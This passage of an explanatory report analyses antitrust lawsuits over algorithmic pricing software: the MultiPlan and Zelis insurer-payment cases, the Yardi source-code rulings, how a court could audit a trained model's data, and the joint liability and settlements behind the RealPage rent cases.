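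The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026. It said that a buyer may bargain aggressively, even with many letters and very short deadlines, and that the practice's losses came from how federal and state law interact with the insurance system. The court said buyers who conspire could face stricter scrutiny, but the practice had described only a customer and its vendor. The vendor's tools lowered payments by many insurers, but this horizontal effect doesn't prove a horizontal agreement.

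The order has no precedential effect, and it is easier to reconcile with Kennelly's ruling than the opposite outcomes suggest. The practice's losses had an obvious alternative cause, the change of law, and the practice had little evidence connecting UnitedHealth to other insurers. The trial judge said the complaint's 331 paragraphs contained no factual allegation plausibly suggesting a conspiracy, according to Becker's *Judge tosses MultiPlan, UnitedHealthcare antitrust lawsuit*.

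The plaintiffs in Illinois had more support for their case, but their claim about pooled data failed. They alleged that Data iSight combined the insurers' confidential figures, citing MultiPlan's white papers on how the program works. But the papers, which the defendants produced, described the program as using only "publicly-available" data. Kennelly accepted that MultiPlan might not have been fully candid in them, but the plaintiffs had to show that pooling was plausible, not merely possible. Competitors are free to study one another's public prices, so without pooling the calculation itself was unremarkable.

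This part of the ruling separates *MultiPlan* from the rent cases and from the Third Circuit's decision on Atlantic City, where the alleged exchange of private data through the software did much to make an agreement plausible. Kennelly relied on alleged statements to the insurers by MultiPlan's staff and in its documents.

In one exchange, MultiPlan allegedly told UnitedHealth enough to work out how UnitedHealth's competitors were calculating their out-of-network payments. A MultiPlan executive emailed UnitedHealth about MultiPlan's ability to bring it "back into alignment with its primary competitor group". The white papers, which MultiPlan allegedly circulated among competitors, described the caps that insurers typically chose. The confidential information in these examples is each insurer's method of deciding what to pay, which MultiPlan knew because it had set up the program for the insurers.

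Kennelly concluded that each insurer knew MultiPlan could align the insurer's payments with those of others that had made the same arrangement. He treated sharing information as against the insurers' own interests, because a firm normally wants to keep its pricing private.

Harrington's objection, that a firm may hand over data only to get better advice, is weaker here than in the rent cases. Wanting better advice can explain why Cigna would tell MultiPlan its settings, but not why it would want MultiPlan to describe them to UnitedHealth. Cigna may not have known, however, that MultiPlan would do so. The exchange and the email are good evidence of what UnitedHealth knew, but much weaker evidence of what the other customers knew, since most of them would have seen only the white papers. A white paper's statement about what insurers "typically" do could be ordinary marketing.

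### Whether an insurer would cut payments alone

Besides the sharing of information, the doctors gave two examples of conduct against self-interest, which courts count as a plus factor.

One of the doctors' allegations was that insurers paid for MultiPlan although cheaper tools existed. Judge Kennelly rejected it. FAIR Health still offered benchmarks, but the doctors hadn't alleged that its service was as good as MultiPlan's or that it would negotiate for the insurer. He found it "peculiar" that UnitedHealth dropped a tool it was developing and used MultiPlan instead, but nobody had alleged that the prototype worked as well.

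He accepted the other example, that an insurer paying less than its rivals would risk losing subscribers. Insurers worry about this risk, which they call "abrasion". The defendants answered that any insurer would want to pay less, even without a conspiracy. Kennelly said he couldn't choose between two plausible explanations on a motion to dismiss.

The answer depends on numbers that neither side had to produce at this stage. Suppose an insurer collects $100 per subscriber and spends $90, of which $5 goes to out-of-network doctors. If it cuts those payments by 40%, it saves $2 and its margin rises from $10 to $12, so it gains by acting alone as long as it loses less than a sixth of its subscribers. An insurer in this position might well come out ahead, whereas in the two-hotel example, a hotel that charged the cartel price alone immediately lost a quarter of its profit.

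The argument is also harder to make for plans that employers fund themselves. The employer keeps the savings, minus any fees, and may prefer an administrator that pays doctors less, as long as employees don't complain too much.

The defendants pointed out that Cigna adopted MultiPlan before other large insurers and that the doctors had shown little sign of subscribers leaving. Kennelly replied that subscribers take time to leave, because doctors must first notice that an insurer consistently underpays and turn its patients away, and only then do patients notice and switch. By then other insurers had signed up. This is a fair explanation of why Cigna didn't suffer, but it also weakens the inference of an agreement, because if the losses come slowly, an insurer could try MultiPlan on its own at little risk and go back if subscribers began to leave.

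### Different settings and the freedom to deviate

The defendants argued that the insurers had not acted in parallel, because they used Data iSight with different settings and could ignore its results. Kennelly thought the plaintiffs had plausibly disputed how much the settings differed in practice. The white papers described typical caps, and the plaintiffs had a chart showing some matching payments. He also reasoned that price fixing doesn't require identical prices.

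The plaintiffs alleged that MultiPlan often sent its rates directly to doctors, which suggested that insurers used little discretion to change them. They also cited Aetna's promise not to reduce a rate that MultiPlan had negotiated for it. This promise would be surprising in a cartel of buyers, because it stops Aetna from paying less. It is better evidence that Aetna had given up some control over the payment than that the insurers had agreed to keep payments low.

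The federal government had supported the plaintiffs on the law two months earlier, though it took no position on the facts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025), dated 26 March, argued that competitors can break Section 1 by jointly using a pricing algorithm even if they don't all use it in the same way. The Supreme Court had said in 1940 that an unlawful agreement can cover "the formula underlying price policies", so the department thought a judge should compare how the firms determined their prices as well as the prices themselves.

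The Department of Justice relied on a 2002 case about corn syrup from the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind Kennelly. The defendants had argued that there could be no conspiracy because they made many sales below their list prices. The Seventh Circuit replied that an agreement on the starting point for bargaining is illegal even if most or all customers end up paying less. On this view, an insurer that often overrode MultiPlan could still be liable if it had agreed with its competitors to start from MultiPlan's figure.

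However, overrides change what the plaintiffs have to prove. An insurer that caps its payments at 250% of the Medicare rate is using a public formula that doesn't require Data iSight. If many insurers choose 250%, the alleged agreement has to be about the cap, and the white papers would matter more than the algorithm in proving it.

The Department of Justice also disputed the defendants' claim that competitors must exchange information directly. It argued that they can do so through an intermediary, and that a company holding several rivals' confidential strategies could program its algorithm to raise profits across the industry. In a footnote, the department suggested that a provider's sales pitch could be an invitation to collude if the provider told each customer that competitors were getting the same pitch and hinted that the software would help them avoid competing. The email about "alignment"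 comes close to that description.

Kennelly's ruling was stricter than the Department of Justice's position in one respect. The department said plaintiffs don't have to define a market in a per se case, but Kennelly required a plausible market, though not proof that the defendants had power in it. He accepted a nationwide market for all out-of-network care, from check-ups to heart surgery, but conceded that the defendants had raised fair concerns about its breadth.

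### Two readings of *Masonite*

Kennelly compared the insurers to the building-materials firms in *Masonite*. Those firms had separately let the hardboard manufacturer set their minimum prices and gradually learned that the others had done the same. He reasoned that MultiPlan's customers had also delegated their calculations to one company and had learned from its promises of alignment that others had too.

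The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, had read *Masonite* more narrowly in 2016 in *In re Nexium*, a case about a drug maker's separate settlements with companies that planned to sell generic versions of its heartburn drug. The First Circuit held that *Masonite* dealt only with the individual contracts between Masonite and each firm. In its view, the Supreme Court could not have found a conspiracy among all the firms, because they had no motive to act jointly, which is an essential element of such a conspiracy.

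Kennelly disagreed in a footnote. He reasoned that the Supreme Court would not have stressed that the firms knew they were part of a larger arrangement if only the separate contracts mattered. He also noted that in 1965 the Seventh Circuit had described *Masonite* as a case about a horizontal conspiracy. Kennelly added that the insurers had a motive to act together, the fear of losing subscribers, so the plaintiffs' claim would overcome the First Circuit's objection anyway.

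Kennelly's reading better explains the emphasis on the larger arrangement. But Masonite, unlike MultiPlan, competed with the firms whose prices it set, so the case supports him less directly than the resemblance suggests. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the insurers had an understanding with one another. If the evidence shows that an insurer could safely cut payments alone, the plaintiffs will lose both a plus factor and Kennelly's fallback answer to the First Circuit.

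### Zelis, an alleged competitor of its customers

The Massachusetts case is closer to *Masonite* on this point. In *In re Zelis Repricing Antitrust Litigation* (Murphy, 2026), six medical and dental practices sued Zelis and five insurers, Aetna, Cigna, Elevance, Humana and UnitedHealth. All five insurers have also faced claims over MultiPlan. The practices alleged that Zelis runs its own networks and buys out-of-network care itself, which Judge Brian Murphy noted nobody had alleged about MultiPlan. If the allegation is true, Zelis's agreements with insurers could be horizontal without any separate agreement among the insurers.

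Zelis denies that it pays such claims directly. Murphy said this "may well be true", but for now he had to accept the practices' allegation that it does. The practices also pleaded a hub-and-spoke conspiracy in case Zelis turned out not to be a competitor.

The practices described two tools. One sets maximum payments from predefined prices. The other is a schedule of rates that doctors typically accept, allegedly drawing on insurers' negotiated in-network rates. Those rates include a discount that doctors give in return for more patients. Out-of-network doctors don't get that benefit, so the practices say the schedule is biased downwards and also improperly pools insurers' rates. One practice received a payment more than 88% below its bill.

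Murphy followed Kennelly on most points and also found the hub-and-spoke claim plausible. He counted as plus factors the risk of losing subscribers, Zelis's alleged sharing of confidential information between competitors, and the insurers' alleged wish to avoid legal scrutiny and bad publicity by having an outside company develop the pricing system. That motive was not in the MultiPlan ruling.

Murphy sits in the First Circuit, so he has to follow *Nexium*. He took the standard for plus factors from it, then cited *Masonite* for the principle that firms can fix prices by delegating pricing decisions. He didn't discuss whether *Nexium* had limited that principle, but he could rule for the practices either way because he had found a motive for joint action.

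One medical group is a plaintiff in both lawsuits, and the defendants complained that it attributes a dominant share of the same market to MultiPlan in one case and a conflicting share to Zelis in the other. Murphy agreed that the allegations seemed inconsistent but left the conflict to be resolved on the evidence. More than 750 payers allegedly used Zelis's tools by 2024, so many insurers probably used both companies' tools. Those insurers could argue that they had a choice of tools and so had not handed their decisions to either, while the doctors could answer that both tools pushed payments in the same direction.

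Some doctors may never get their claims before a jury, because earlier in March Murphy sent certain plaintiffs' claims against Aetna, Elevance and UnitedHealth to private arbitration. HFMA's *Out-of-network pricing lawsuits test MultiPlan, Zelis business models* (2026) notes that the insurers could avoid liability to a whole class of doctors if other doctors have similar contracts. Certification of a nationwide class is also uncertain. In a dental insurance case that both Kennelly and Murphy cited, a court accepted the national claim at first but refused to certify a national class after five years of evidence.

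Zelis told HFMA that the ruling was procedural and the lawsuit had no merit. UnitedHealth filed its answer in *In re Zelis Repricing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) in August, denying even the introductory account of how insurers, employers, patients and doctors deal with one another.

### Preparing for trial in Illinois

MultiPlan's defence has changed little since the June 2025 ruling. The company says that its services reduce employers' costs and that Data iSight uses public data, not competitors' figures, as Fierce Healthcare's *Judge denies MultiPlan, payers' motions to toss price-fixing litigation* reported. It also says that insurers receive only recommendations.

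In 2026 the defendants tried to add another defence, "unclean hands", which can bar a claim by someone who has also behaved wrongly. They wanted to argue that the doctors had inflated their bills. Kennelly refused on 24 June, ruling that such defences can't hinder enforcement of federal antitrust law, according to *MultiPlan Litigation Update June 2026* (2026) by the Colorado Medical Society, one of the plaintiffs. Inflated bills could still matter if a jury has to work out what a competitive payment would have been.

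Two days later Kennelly allowed several plaintiffs who had sued only MultiPlan to add insurers as defendants. HFMA reports that 17 insurers are eligible, including companies affiliated with Aetna, Cigna and UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs now want the software's users, as well as its provider, held responsible for the same payments.

The request grew out of the plaintiffs' evidence gathering, which included an effort to obtain phone records and text messages. They argued in March that the number of contacts between competitors could support their case even if nobody could recover what was said. Calls between two insurers would be stronger evidence than calls between an insurer and MultiPlan, since a customer has ordinary reasons to call its supplier.

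The court has chosen 36 test cases, with plaintiffs ranging from large hospital groups to independent practices. In April the first trial was due in December 2027, but by the summer HFMA reported projected dates in early 2028. The plaintiffs say their losses could exceed $100 billion before the court triples them. They estimated losses of $19 billion for 2020 alone.

Romero (2026), in *New lawsuit accuses MultiPlan, insurers of out-of-network pricing "cartel"*, reported on another complaint, from July 2026, that named MultiPlan and about two dozen insurers and plan administrators. It alleged that the effects had reached insurers that never used MultiPlan. This is economically plausible. In Harrington's model, sellers outside a cartel raise their prices as it grows, and an insurer outside a buyers' cartel could similarly pay doctors less without losing them to better-paying rivals. Because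 such an insurer would not have joined any agreement, the doctors would have to recover that part of their loss from the companies that did.

The Colorado Medical Society reports that the parties have also talked to Kennelly about producing source code. The code could show whether the white papers were right to deny that Data iSight uses insurers' private data. It can't show what MultiPlan's executives told UnitedHealth about its competitors, so that part of the case will depend on emails and testimony.

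## A ruling on evidence: the source code of Yardi's software

In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a judge could check the software instead of assuming that the plaintiffs had described it correctly. Tenants sued Yardi and five property managers in a California state court in February 2024 over the rent-setting program also at issue in *Duffy*. Yardi, which had since renamed the program Revenue IQ, gave the tenants the program's source code. Judge Michael Markman then granted summary judgment to Yardi and the two managers that had joined its request. Koenig (2025) reports in *'Forthright' Yardi Source Code Production Beats Rent Suit* that Yardi's lawyers called the ruling the first to reject such claims by looking at the code.

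Accounts of the case disagree about the date of the ruling. Inside Class Actions, a law firm's blog, gives 20 October 2025. But Markman's order, an exhibit to Alameda County Superior Court's *Proposed Final Judgment*, is dated and file-stamped 6 October, and Yardi (2025) published a statement about its victory on 9 October. The clerk served the resulting judgment on the parties on 20 October, which probably explains the confusion.

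### Starting with one question

Plaintiffs in an antitrust case normally ask for emails, contracts and testimony on every part of their claim. In October 2024 the parties in *Mach* agreed to limit the first phase of evidence to whether and how Yardi's software used its customers' pricing data "to inform, train, or otherwise calculate" recommendations to other customers. Yardi says it had asked the court for this opportunity. Its motion for summary judgment relied on the evidence from that phase.

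The subject matched the tenants' complaint, which described a "give to get" deal. The landlords allegedly let Yardi take confidential rents and occupancy figures from Voyager, where they kept their leasing records, knowing Yardi would use the figures to calculate their competitors' rents. In return, they would get recommendations based on those competitors' figures. Markman had earlier let the complaint proceed on grounds similar to Judge Lasnik's in *Duffy*.

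On summary judgment, the defendants first had to show that there was no price-fixing agreement. The tenants then had to produce evidence tending to exclude the possibility that the landlords acted independently. This test is much harder to meet than the one for a complaint, because evidence that fits independent action just as well as collusion is not enough.

### What the code showed

Alameda County Superior Court's order describes three kinds of data that matter to the dispute.

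| Data | Where it came from | What Revenue IQ did with it |
|---|---|---|
| A landlord's own leasing records | The landlord entered them | Used them for that landlord's recommendations only |
| Rents at comparable buildings | Yardi's agents telephoned landlords while posing as renters | Could use them in recommendations, typically for three to five buildings that the user had chosen |
| Nationwide coefficients | Aggregated system data | Applied them as weights to a building's own data, to forecast how many apartments would be available in 30 days |

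Markman found that Revenue IQ could not use the records one landlord entered to recommend rents to another. It also didn't choose or suggest comparable buildings. Yardi boasted of higher rents in its marketing, but did not suggest there that it used one customer's private data to advise another.

The tenants replied that competitors' prices still entered the software through the telephone surveys. A surveyed rent could serve as a comparable, and the tenants said it could also affect the 30-day forecast. They also objected to Yardi calling this information public, because its agents had instructions not to identify themselves or say they were conducting a survey.

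Markman agreed that information can be both public and commercially sensitive. But the surveys seemed to him "the exact opposite" of the alleged deal, because Yardi was taking prices from landlords who had not agreed to provide them. This is a good answer to the give-to-get theory, because a landlord who tells a caller the rent on an empty apartment is doing what landlords do with every prospective tenant.

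Some of the broader descriptions of the ruling are inaccurate, because Yardi's agents may well have telephoned landlords who were also its customers, and a customer's rent could reach a competitor's recommendation that way. In the order's conclusion, Markman says more carefully that the program does not use sensitive information "obtained by agreement" from one landlord to advise another.

### The missing agreement

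The tenants made two price-fixing claims under the Cartwright Act, California's antitrust law, one about an agreement among the landlords and one about agreements between each landlord and Yardi. A third claim, under the state's unfair competition law, depended on those two. All three required an anticompetitive agreement, and the tenants had relied on the exchange of data to prove one. Without that exchange, the only agreements before Markman were software licences.

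The claim about agreements with Yardi could have mattered more in California than elsewhere because the Cartwright Act, unlike federal law, makes vertical price fixing illegal per se. A landlord who promised Yardi to charge the recommended rent might therefore break California law even if no other landlord had made the same promise. Markman found no such promise in the evidence.

The tenants then argued that they didn't need to prove any exchange of data. They now claimed that Yardi had invited landlords to adopt a common algorithm to beat the market and that the landlords had accepted, so it didn't matter what data the algorithm used.

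They relied on a federal case in Minnesota about pork producers that subscribed to the same industry reports. Each report began with a list of the participating companies, so the producers knew who else was involved. Markman replied that nothing comparable connected the landlords, and that there was no evidence they had even agreed to use Revenue IQ together. He added that using the same software as a competitor isn't an antitrust violation, and found the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Gibson* persuasive on this point.

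Markman also thought the new theory would probably fall under the rule of reason, which would require the tenants to prove market power. He expected that to be exceptionally difficult in the market they had defined, which was all rental property in California. He did not base the decision on this reasoning.

### Claims that don't depend on pooled data

The ruling is strong evidence that Revenue IQ did not pool landlords' confidential records in the way the tenants had alleged. It is weaker evidence that the landlords had no agreement of any kind, because the first phase of evidence was about the software's use of data rather than what the landlords said to each other. Emails between landlords, or notes of what Yardi's sales staff told them about their competitors, would have been more relevant to the tenants' second theory. However, the tenants had accepted that the software would be examined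 first, and they still had to produce some evidence once Yardi had made its case.

The tenants were right that price fixing doesn't require confidential data. The *MultiPlan* case proceeded even though the claim about pooling failed. Evidence like MultiPlan's email to UnitedHealth would be just as damaging to a provider whose software used only public data.

A program can also pursue a shared objective without pooling its clients' data. In the earlier example of two hotels, a program could keep each hotel's records separate and still recommend the cartel price of 50 to both. An expert who checked the code only for use of one hotel's data in the other's recommendation would find nothing wrong. To detect the shared objective, the expert would have to examine what the program maximises, in particular whether it counts a guest that one client loses to another as a loss. Markman's order does not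 analyse Revenue IQ's objective.

If landlords chose the same program independently, both *Mach* and *Gibson* are against the plaintiffs. If they agreed to follow its recommendations, neither case protects the landlords, as Markman acknowledged by citing Judge Bea's footnote on such agreements. So Yardi went too far in announcing that its software "is not and cannot be a vehicle for unlawful price fixing". Competitors can agree to follow almost any recommendation, including one from a program that handles their data properly. Markman also applied the Cartwright Act as it stood before California's 2025 statute on shared pricing algorithms took effect.

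Inside Class Actions concludes that software companies can defend themselves effectively by showing early that their products don't use customers' private data to advise others. That seems right when the plaintiffs' case depends on the pooling of such data. Plaintiffs can respond by pleading from the start that there was an agreement to follow the software, and by insisting on evidence from its users as well as its provider.

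### The same defence in *Duffy*

In November 2025 Yardi tried the defence again in federal court in Washington, saying the source code it had turned over confirmed that its software didn't rely on competitors' confidential data, according to Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al*. A California trial court's reading of California law doesn't bind a federal judge applying the Sherman Act, so Yardi had to persuade Lasnik separately.

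The renters wanted more evidence before the court decided. Yardi answered in February 2026 that the renters hadn't identified what else they might need. *Renters Fight Yardi's Quick Win Bid In Antitrust Case* (Monterose, 2026) reports that a few days later the renters asked for information about how Yardi's employees had allegedly pushed landlords to raise rents. According to Multifamily Dive, they had also alleged that landlords discussed prices directly with competitors through market surveys. Source code can't confirm or refute either allegation, since both concern what people said.

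On 30 March Lasnik dismissed ten property managers because they had no relevant connection with Washington. He wrote that the alleged conspiracy might have affected rents there, but that this was not the managers' goal. The decision had nothing to do with how the software worked, and Yardi and the defendants with ties to the state remained in the case.

In the latest ruling, from around October 2026, the court largely denied Yardi's request for summary judgment and allowed the renters to seek evidence from landlords, according to Law360's *Landlord Discovery Greenlit In Yardi Rental Rate Software Suit*. The code that ended the California case was not enough to end this one. But the renters haven't won the argument about pooling, and Yardi may still prevail once they have seen the landlords' records.

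### Why reading the code works for an ordinary program

In a conventional pricing program, the code specifies where each number comes from. An expert can trace the recommended rent back to the database queries behind it and check whether each query retrieves only the current client's leases or can include other clients' leases, as a query for all leases within three kilometres could. The expert can then test this by changing one landlord's records, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether a competitor's recommendation changes.

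Examining source code can show what a program is able to do, which emails and testimony rarely can. But the findings apply only to the version the expert examines, so a court also needs the update history and each client's settings. The expert must also find out who filled the database. In *Mach*, the code could show that Revenue IQ read a table of comparable rents, but it took other evidence to show that Yardi had obtained those rents by telephone.

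Yardi's nationwide coefficients are harder to trace. Suppose a building's own records suggest that 20 apartments will be available next month, and the program multiplies this by a winter coefficient of 0.8 to get 16. The multiplication is visible in the code, but the reason for choosing 0.8 isn't, because someone calculated that number earlier from other data. If that data included private leases from Yardi's customers, those leases slightly and indirectly influenced every customer's forecast. An expert could find out by obtaining the original data and repeating the calculation. Markman's order mentions that the nationwide trends include prices, but not whose.

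### Which records would show pooling in a trained model

A neural network has the same problem on a far larger scale. It computes its answers from millions or billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The code that runs the network multiplies and adds these weights in the same way no matter whose data trained them, so a provider could hand over all of that code without revealing whether it had used competitors' confidential records.

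A court would need the training data, or at least the programs that assembled it and a list of where each part came from. Training is one of the stages at which RealPage allegedly pooled landlords' data. The provider's contracts would also help, since they normally set out whether it may train on customers' data, but they only establish what it was allowed to do.

The court would also need any fine-tuning sets, the smaller collections of examples a provider uses to adapt a trained model to a particular job. These could include a history of which recommendations clients accepted or rejected. If a provider fine-tunes one shared model on that history, each client's pricing decisions affect the advice its competitors receive, even if the provider has removed the clients' names. Fine-tuning a separate copy for each client on that client's history alone would avoid this, provided the shared original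 had not already learned from the clients' data.

Information can also reach a model after training. Many systems use retrieval: they search a collection of documents when a user asks a question and add the results to the model's input. Ordinary inspection works well here, because conventional code controls which documents the system may search for each client. The court would need the collection as it stood at the time, along with the access rules.

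Finally, it would need logs of the model's inputs and outputs. A complete log of a recommendation would include the provider's standing instructions, the client's figures and any documents the system retrieved, so the log could reveal that the input contained a competitor's occupancy rate. The instructions might also show that the provider had told the model to avoid undercutting other clients. Logs are the easiest of these records to lose, because providers often delete them on a schedule and rerunning the model may not reproduce the original answer.

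An expert could test retrieval by changing a competitor's document and repeating the same request many times, to separate the effect of the change from the model's random variation. Testing the training data takes more computation, because the expert would have to retrain the model without one client's records and compare the recommendations. That may be practical for a small pricing model or a fine-tuned version, but hardly for a very large one. An easier test is to prompt the model for a confidential figure. If it outputs an exact figure that it could not have obtained elsewhere, the figure was very probably in its training data. A failure to output the figure proves little, because a model can learn from records it can't reproduce.

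Even with all these records, a judge would have to decide how much competitors' data must influence a recommended rent to count as pooling. Removing one competitor's leases from a training set of millions might change the recommendation by a few cents, while removing every competitor's might change it a lot. *Mach* offers little guidance, because Markman granted summary judgment without discussing whether the nationwide coefficients drew on customers' records.

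## Who pays: joint liability and the settlements

The rent cases have produced few rulings, but landlords have agreed to pay tenants about $360 million. RealPage has not settled with the tenants. The landlords were willing to settle largely because of how American antitrust law divides a loss among conspirators.

### One bill for all the conspirators

A private plaintiff who proves an antitrust violation recovers three times the actual loss, plus legal fees. Each conspirator is liable for the whole amount, not just the part it caused or gained from, so the plaintiff can collect everything from any conspirator able to pay.

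A conspirator that pays damages can't make the others reimburse it. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), a customer accused a concrete company in New Orleans of fixing prices with its rivals. The company tried to bring other concrete firms into the case so that they would share any damages. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust statutes give a defendant no right to this sharing, called contribution, and that only Congress could create one. It reasoned that Congress had meant triple damages to punish and deter, "not to ameliorate the liability of wrongdoers". Congress has since softened the rule only for a firm that reports a cartel under the Justice Department's leniency program and helps the plaintiffs. That firm can owe just the actual damages on its own sales.

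Suppose ten landlords of equal size use the same pricing tool, and a jury finds that they and the provider conspired. Tenants overpaid by $100 million, or $10 million per landlord, and the court triples this to $300 million. If one landlord settled before trial for $30 million, the tenants can collect the remaining $270 million from any one of the other nine landlords or from the provider. The provider owes that sum even if it received no rent and earned only a few million dollars in fees.

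Courts subtract a settlement after tripling the damages. If they subtracted it first, $70 million would remain to be tripled, and the other defendants would owe only $210 million.

### The cost of being last

The landlord in this example paid exactly a tenth of the $300 million, so its settlement left the others no worse off. Landlords that settle early usually pay less than that share. If nine landlords settle for $10 million each, the tenants can demand the remaining $210 million from the tenth, which is 21 times the extra rent it collected.

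This prospect can frighten even a landlord that expects to win. With a 5% chance of losing at trial, the last landlord faces an expected loss of $10.5 million, so it would do better to settle for $10 million. If all ten had stayed in the case and split any judgment equally, each would have faced an expected loss of $1.5 million at the same odds. Every landlord would be better off if nobody settled, but none wants to be the last one in the case. The Supreme Court knew in 1981 that critics considered the rule unfair, and left the complaint to Congress.

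Defendants can protect themselves by agreeing before trial how they would divide a judgment. Such a contract doesn't depend on the right the Court refused to create. But a landlord that expects a cheap early settlement has little reason to sign one.

### What an indemnity clause can do

In an indemnity clause, one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses the other suffers. A software provider might promise to cover its customers if tenants sue them, or might require each customer to cover claims about the data that the customer supplies.

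An indemnity clause shifts losses between the provider and the user, but it doesn't bind the tenants, who can still collect the full judgment from either. It is also worth no more than the company that made the promise can pay, and software contracts often cap the amount. If a landlord pays $270 million and its provider has promised to cover losses up to one year's fees of $500,000, the landlord gets $500,000 back.

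A court might refuse to enforce the indemnity clause. Judges are often reluctant to enforce a promise to cover someone's deliberate wrongdoing, because a firm that can pass on a penalty has less reason to obey the law. An indemnity for price fixing would also give a conspirator, by contract, much of the contribution that the Supreme Court refused to allow in *Texas Industries*. A court is more likely to enforce a clause that covers legal costs or a settlement without a finding of fault.

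A contract clause that keeps a user's data out of the pool may protect the user better. The District of Columbia sued AvalonBay along with RealPage and other landlords. Smart Cities Dive reports that the court dismissed AvalonBay from the case in May 2024 because its contract ruled out sharing its pricing and supply data.

### What the landlords paid tenants

The tenants' class action in Tennessee produced two rounds of settlements. In October 2025, Greystar, the country's largest landlord, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $141 million (Rico 2025). The tenants' lawyers filed a second round, worth $218 million, in May 2026 (Multifamily Dive). The court gave final approval on 15 October 2026 to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, totaling $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the firms representing the tenants.

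| Defendant | Round | Payment to tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Equity Residential | Second | $56 million |
| Camden | Second | $53 million |
| Mid-America | Second | $53 million |
| Greystar | First | $50 million |
| Cortland | Second | $18 million |
| Lincoln | Second | $12 million |
| Highmark | Second | $7.5 million |
| RPM Living | Second | $7.5 million |
| Related | Second | $5 million |
| Sares Regis | Second | $3 million |
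| Trammell Crow and Crow Holdings | Second | $2.125 million |
| Rose Associates | Second | $1 million |
| The other 25 settlements | First | $91.8 million together |

The settlements averaged about $5.5 million in the first round and $20 million in the second. The increase fits the incentive to settle early, but the landlords' size explains part of it. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), which cites the court filings, notes that the largest remaining defendants had stayed out of the first round. Greystar's settlement is stronger evidence of the incentive. Greystar manages about 900,000 apartments, yet it settled for less than Mid-America, a much smaller company, agreed to pay a few months later. The comparison is imperfect, because Greystar manages many of its apartments for other owners, who receive the rent.

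All of this money comes from RealPage's customers. The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists every settling defendant, and RealPage is not among them. The approval quoted in Strupp's November report dismisses the claims only against the defendants that settled, although the report's headline said the case had wrapped up. Robins Kaplan lists RealPage as a defendant, as does *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, from its co-counsel Hausfeld. Robins Kaplan also says the litigation continues against the defendants that haven't settled.

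RealPage could therefore still owe more than all its customers together. The $360 million covers triple damages on an overcharge of $120 million. If a jury held RealPage liable and found a larger overcharge, the remaining defendants would owe three dollars for every dollar above $120 million, and the tenants could collect all of it from RealPage. An overcharge of $120 million is only $40 per apartment over the seven years that the settlements cover, based on the Justice Department's figure of about 3 million apartments priced by the two programs that pooled data.

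The settling landlords have also promised to help the tenants with the rest of the case. Patterson Belknap reports that the landlords must hand over documents and data, answer written questions and provide witnesses for trial. They also agreed to stop giving RealPage private data for use in its recommendations to competitors.

### What governments collected

RealPage's only known payment went to Nevada. In a September 2025 settlement, it agreed to contribute $200,000 to rent relief for low-income residents, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Secures Relief for Tenants, Reaches Settlement in Lawsuit*. It paid the federal government nothing because its settlement with the Justice Department only restricts how it may collect and use data.

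Landlords have paid governments more. Nine states that had joined the federal lawsuit settled with Greystar for $7 million in November 2025, and with LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, for another $7 million in June 2026.

The District of Columbia filed its own suit in November 2023 and has since settled with five landlords. The sums below come from its attorney general's announcements: *Attorney General Schwalb Secures Over $1 Million from District Landlord*, *Attorney General Schwalb Secures $1.4 Million from Two DC Landlords*, and a third that the blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *JBG Smith and Mid-America Apartments Settle in OAG Lawsuit*.

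| Landlord | Date | Payment | Apartments in the District | Payment per apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W.C. Smith | June 2025 | just over $1 million | over 9,000 | about $115 |
| Bell Partners | June 2026 | $700,000 | over 1,300 | about $540 |
| Avenue5 | June 2026 | $700,000 | 667 | about $1,050 |
| JBG Smith and Mid-America | September 2026 | $9.3 million together | about 4,800 | about $1,950 |

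The first landlord to settle paid far less per apartment than those that followed. The price of settling may have risen as the District gathered evidence, or the evidence may have been stronger against some landlords than others. These per-apartment figures are also rough, because a landlord didn't necessarily use RealPage in every building. The District accused Avenue5 of using it in three properties and Bell Partners in two.

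### The attorneys general against the class settlements

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and the District of Columbia objected to the first round of class settlements with landlords. They wrote that the payments "reflect very low recoveries compared to the harms suffered", according to Bisnow's *States Urge Judge To Reject Settlements In RealPage Rent-Fixing Lawsuit*. They also objected that the settlements didn't forbid software that keeps parts of a rent from falling below competitors' rates.

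The final total looks modest for each tenant. Spread over 3 million apartments, $360 million is $120 per apartment for seven years, before legal fees. The class also includes tenants in buildings that used RealPage's older program, LRO, and they will reduce each share, but tenants who file no claim will leave more for the rest. Whether $120 is too little depends on how much the software raised rents and how likely the tenants were to win.

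The states also wanted to protect their own lawsuits. A state can sue for fines, or for damages on behalf of its residents, and those residents were about to give up their claims against the settling landlords. *State AGs Continue Actions Against “RealPage Landlords,” Multistate Settles for $7 Million* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attorneys general said their suits were easier to win than the class action and that they had more evidence. The landlords answered that the settlements also released the claims the states were bringing for residents, according to *Judge Grants Preliminary Approval for $141M in RealPage Settlements* by Hughes Hubbard, a law firm that represents one of the landlords.

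In July 2026 Judge Crenshaw ruled that the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but that the class settlements bar their claims on behalf of residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The five jurisdictions tried again in August to join the proceedings. Crenshaw refused but said he would consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*. He then approved the settlements.

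The ruling prevents landlords from paying twice for the same overcharge, but it also stops the attorneys general from adding to a recovery they consider too small. Governments can still pursue a landlord that has settled with its tenants. Mid-America paid the class $53 million and then also settled with the District.

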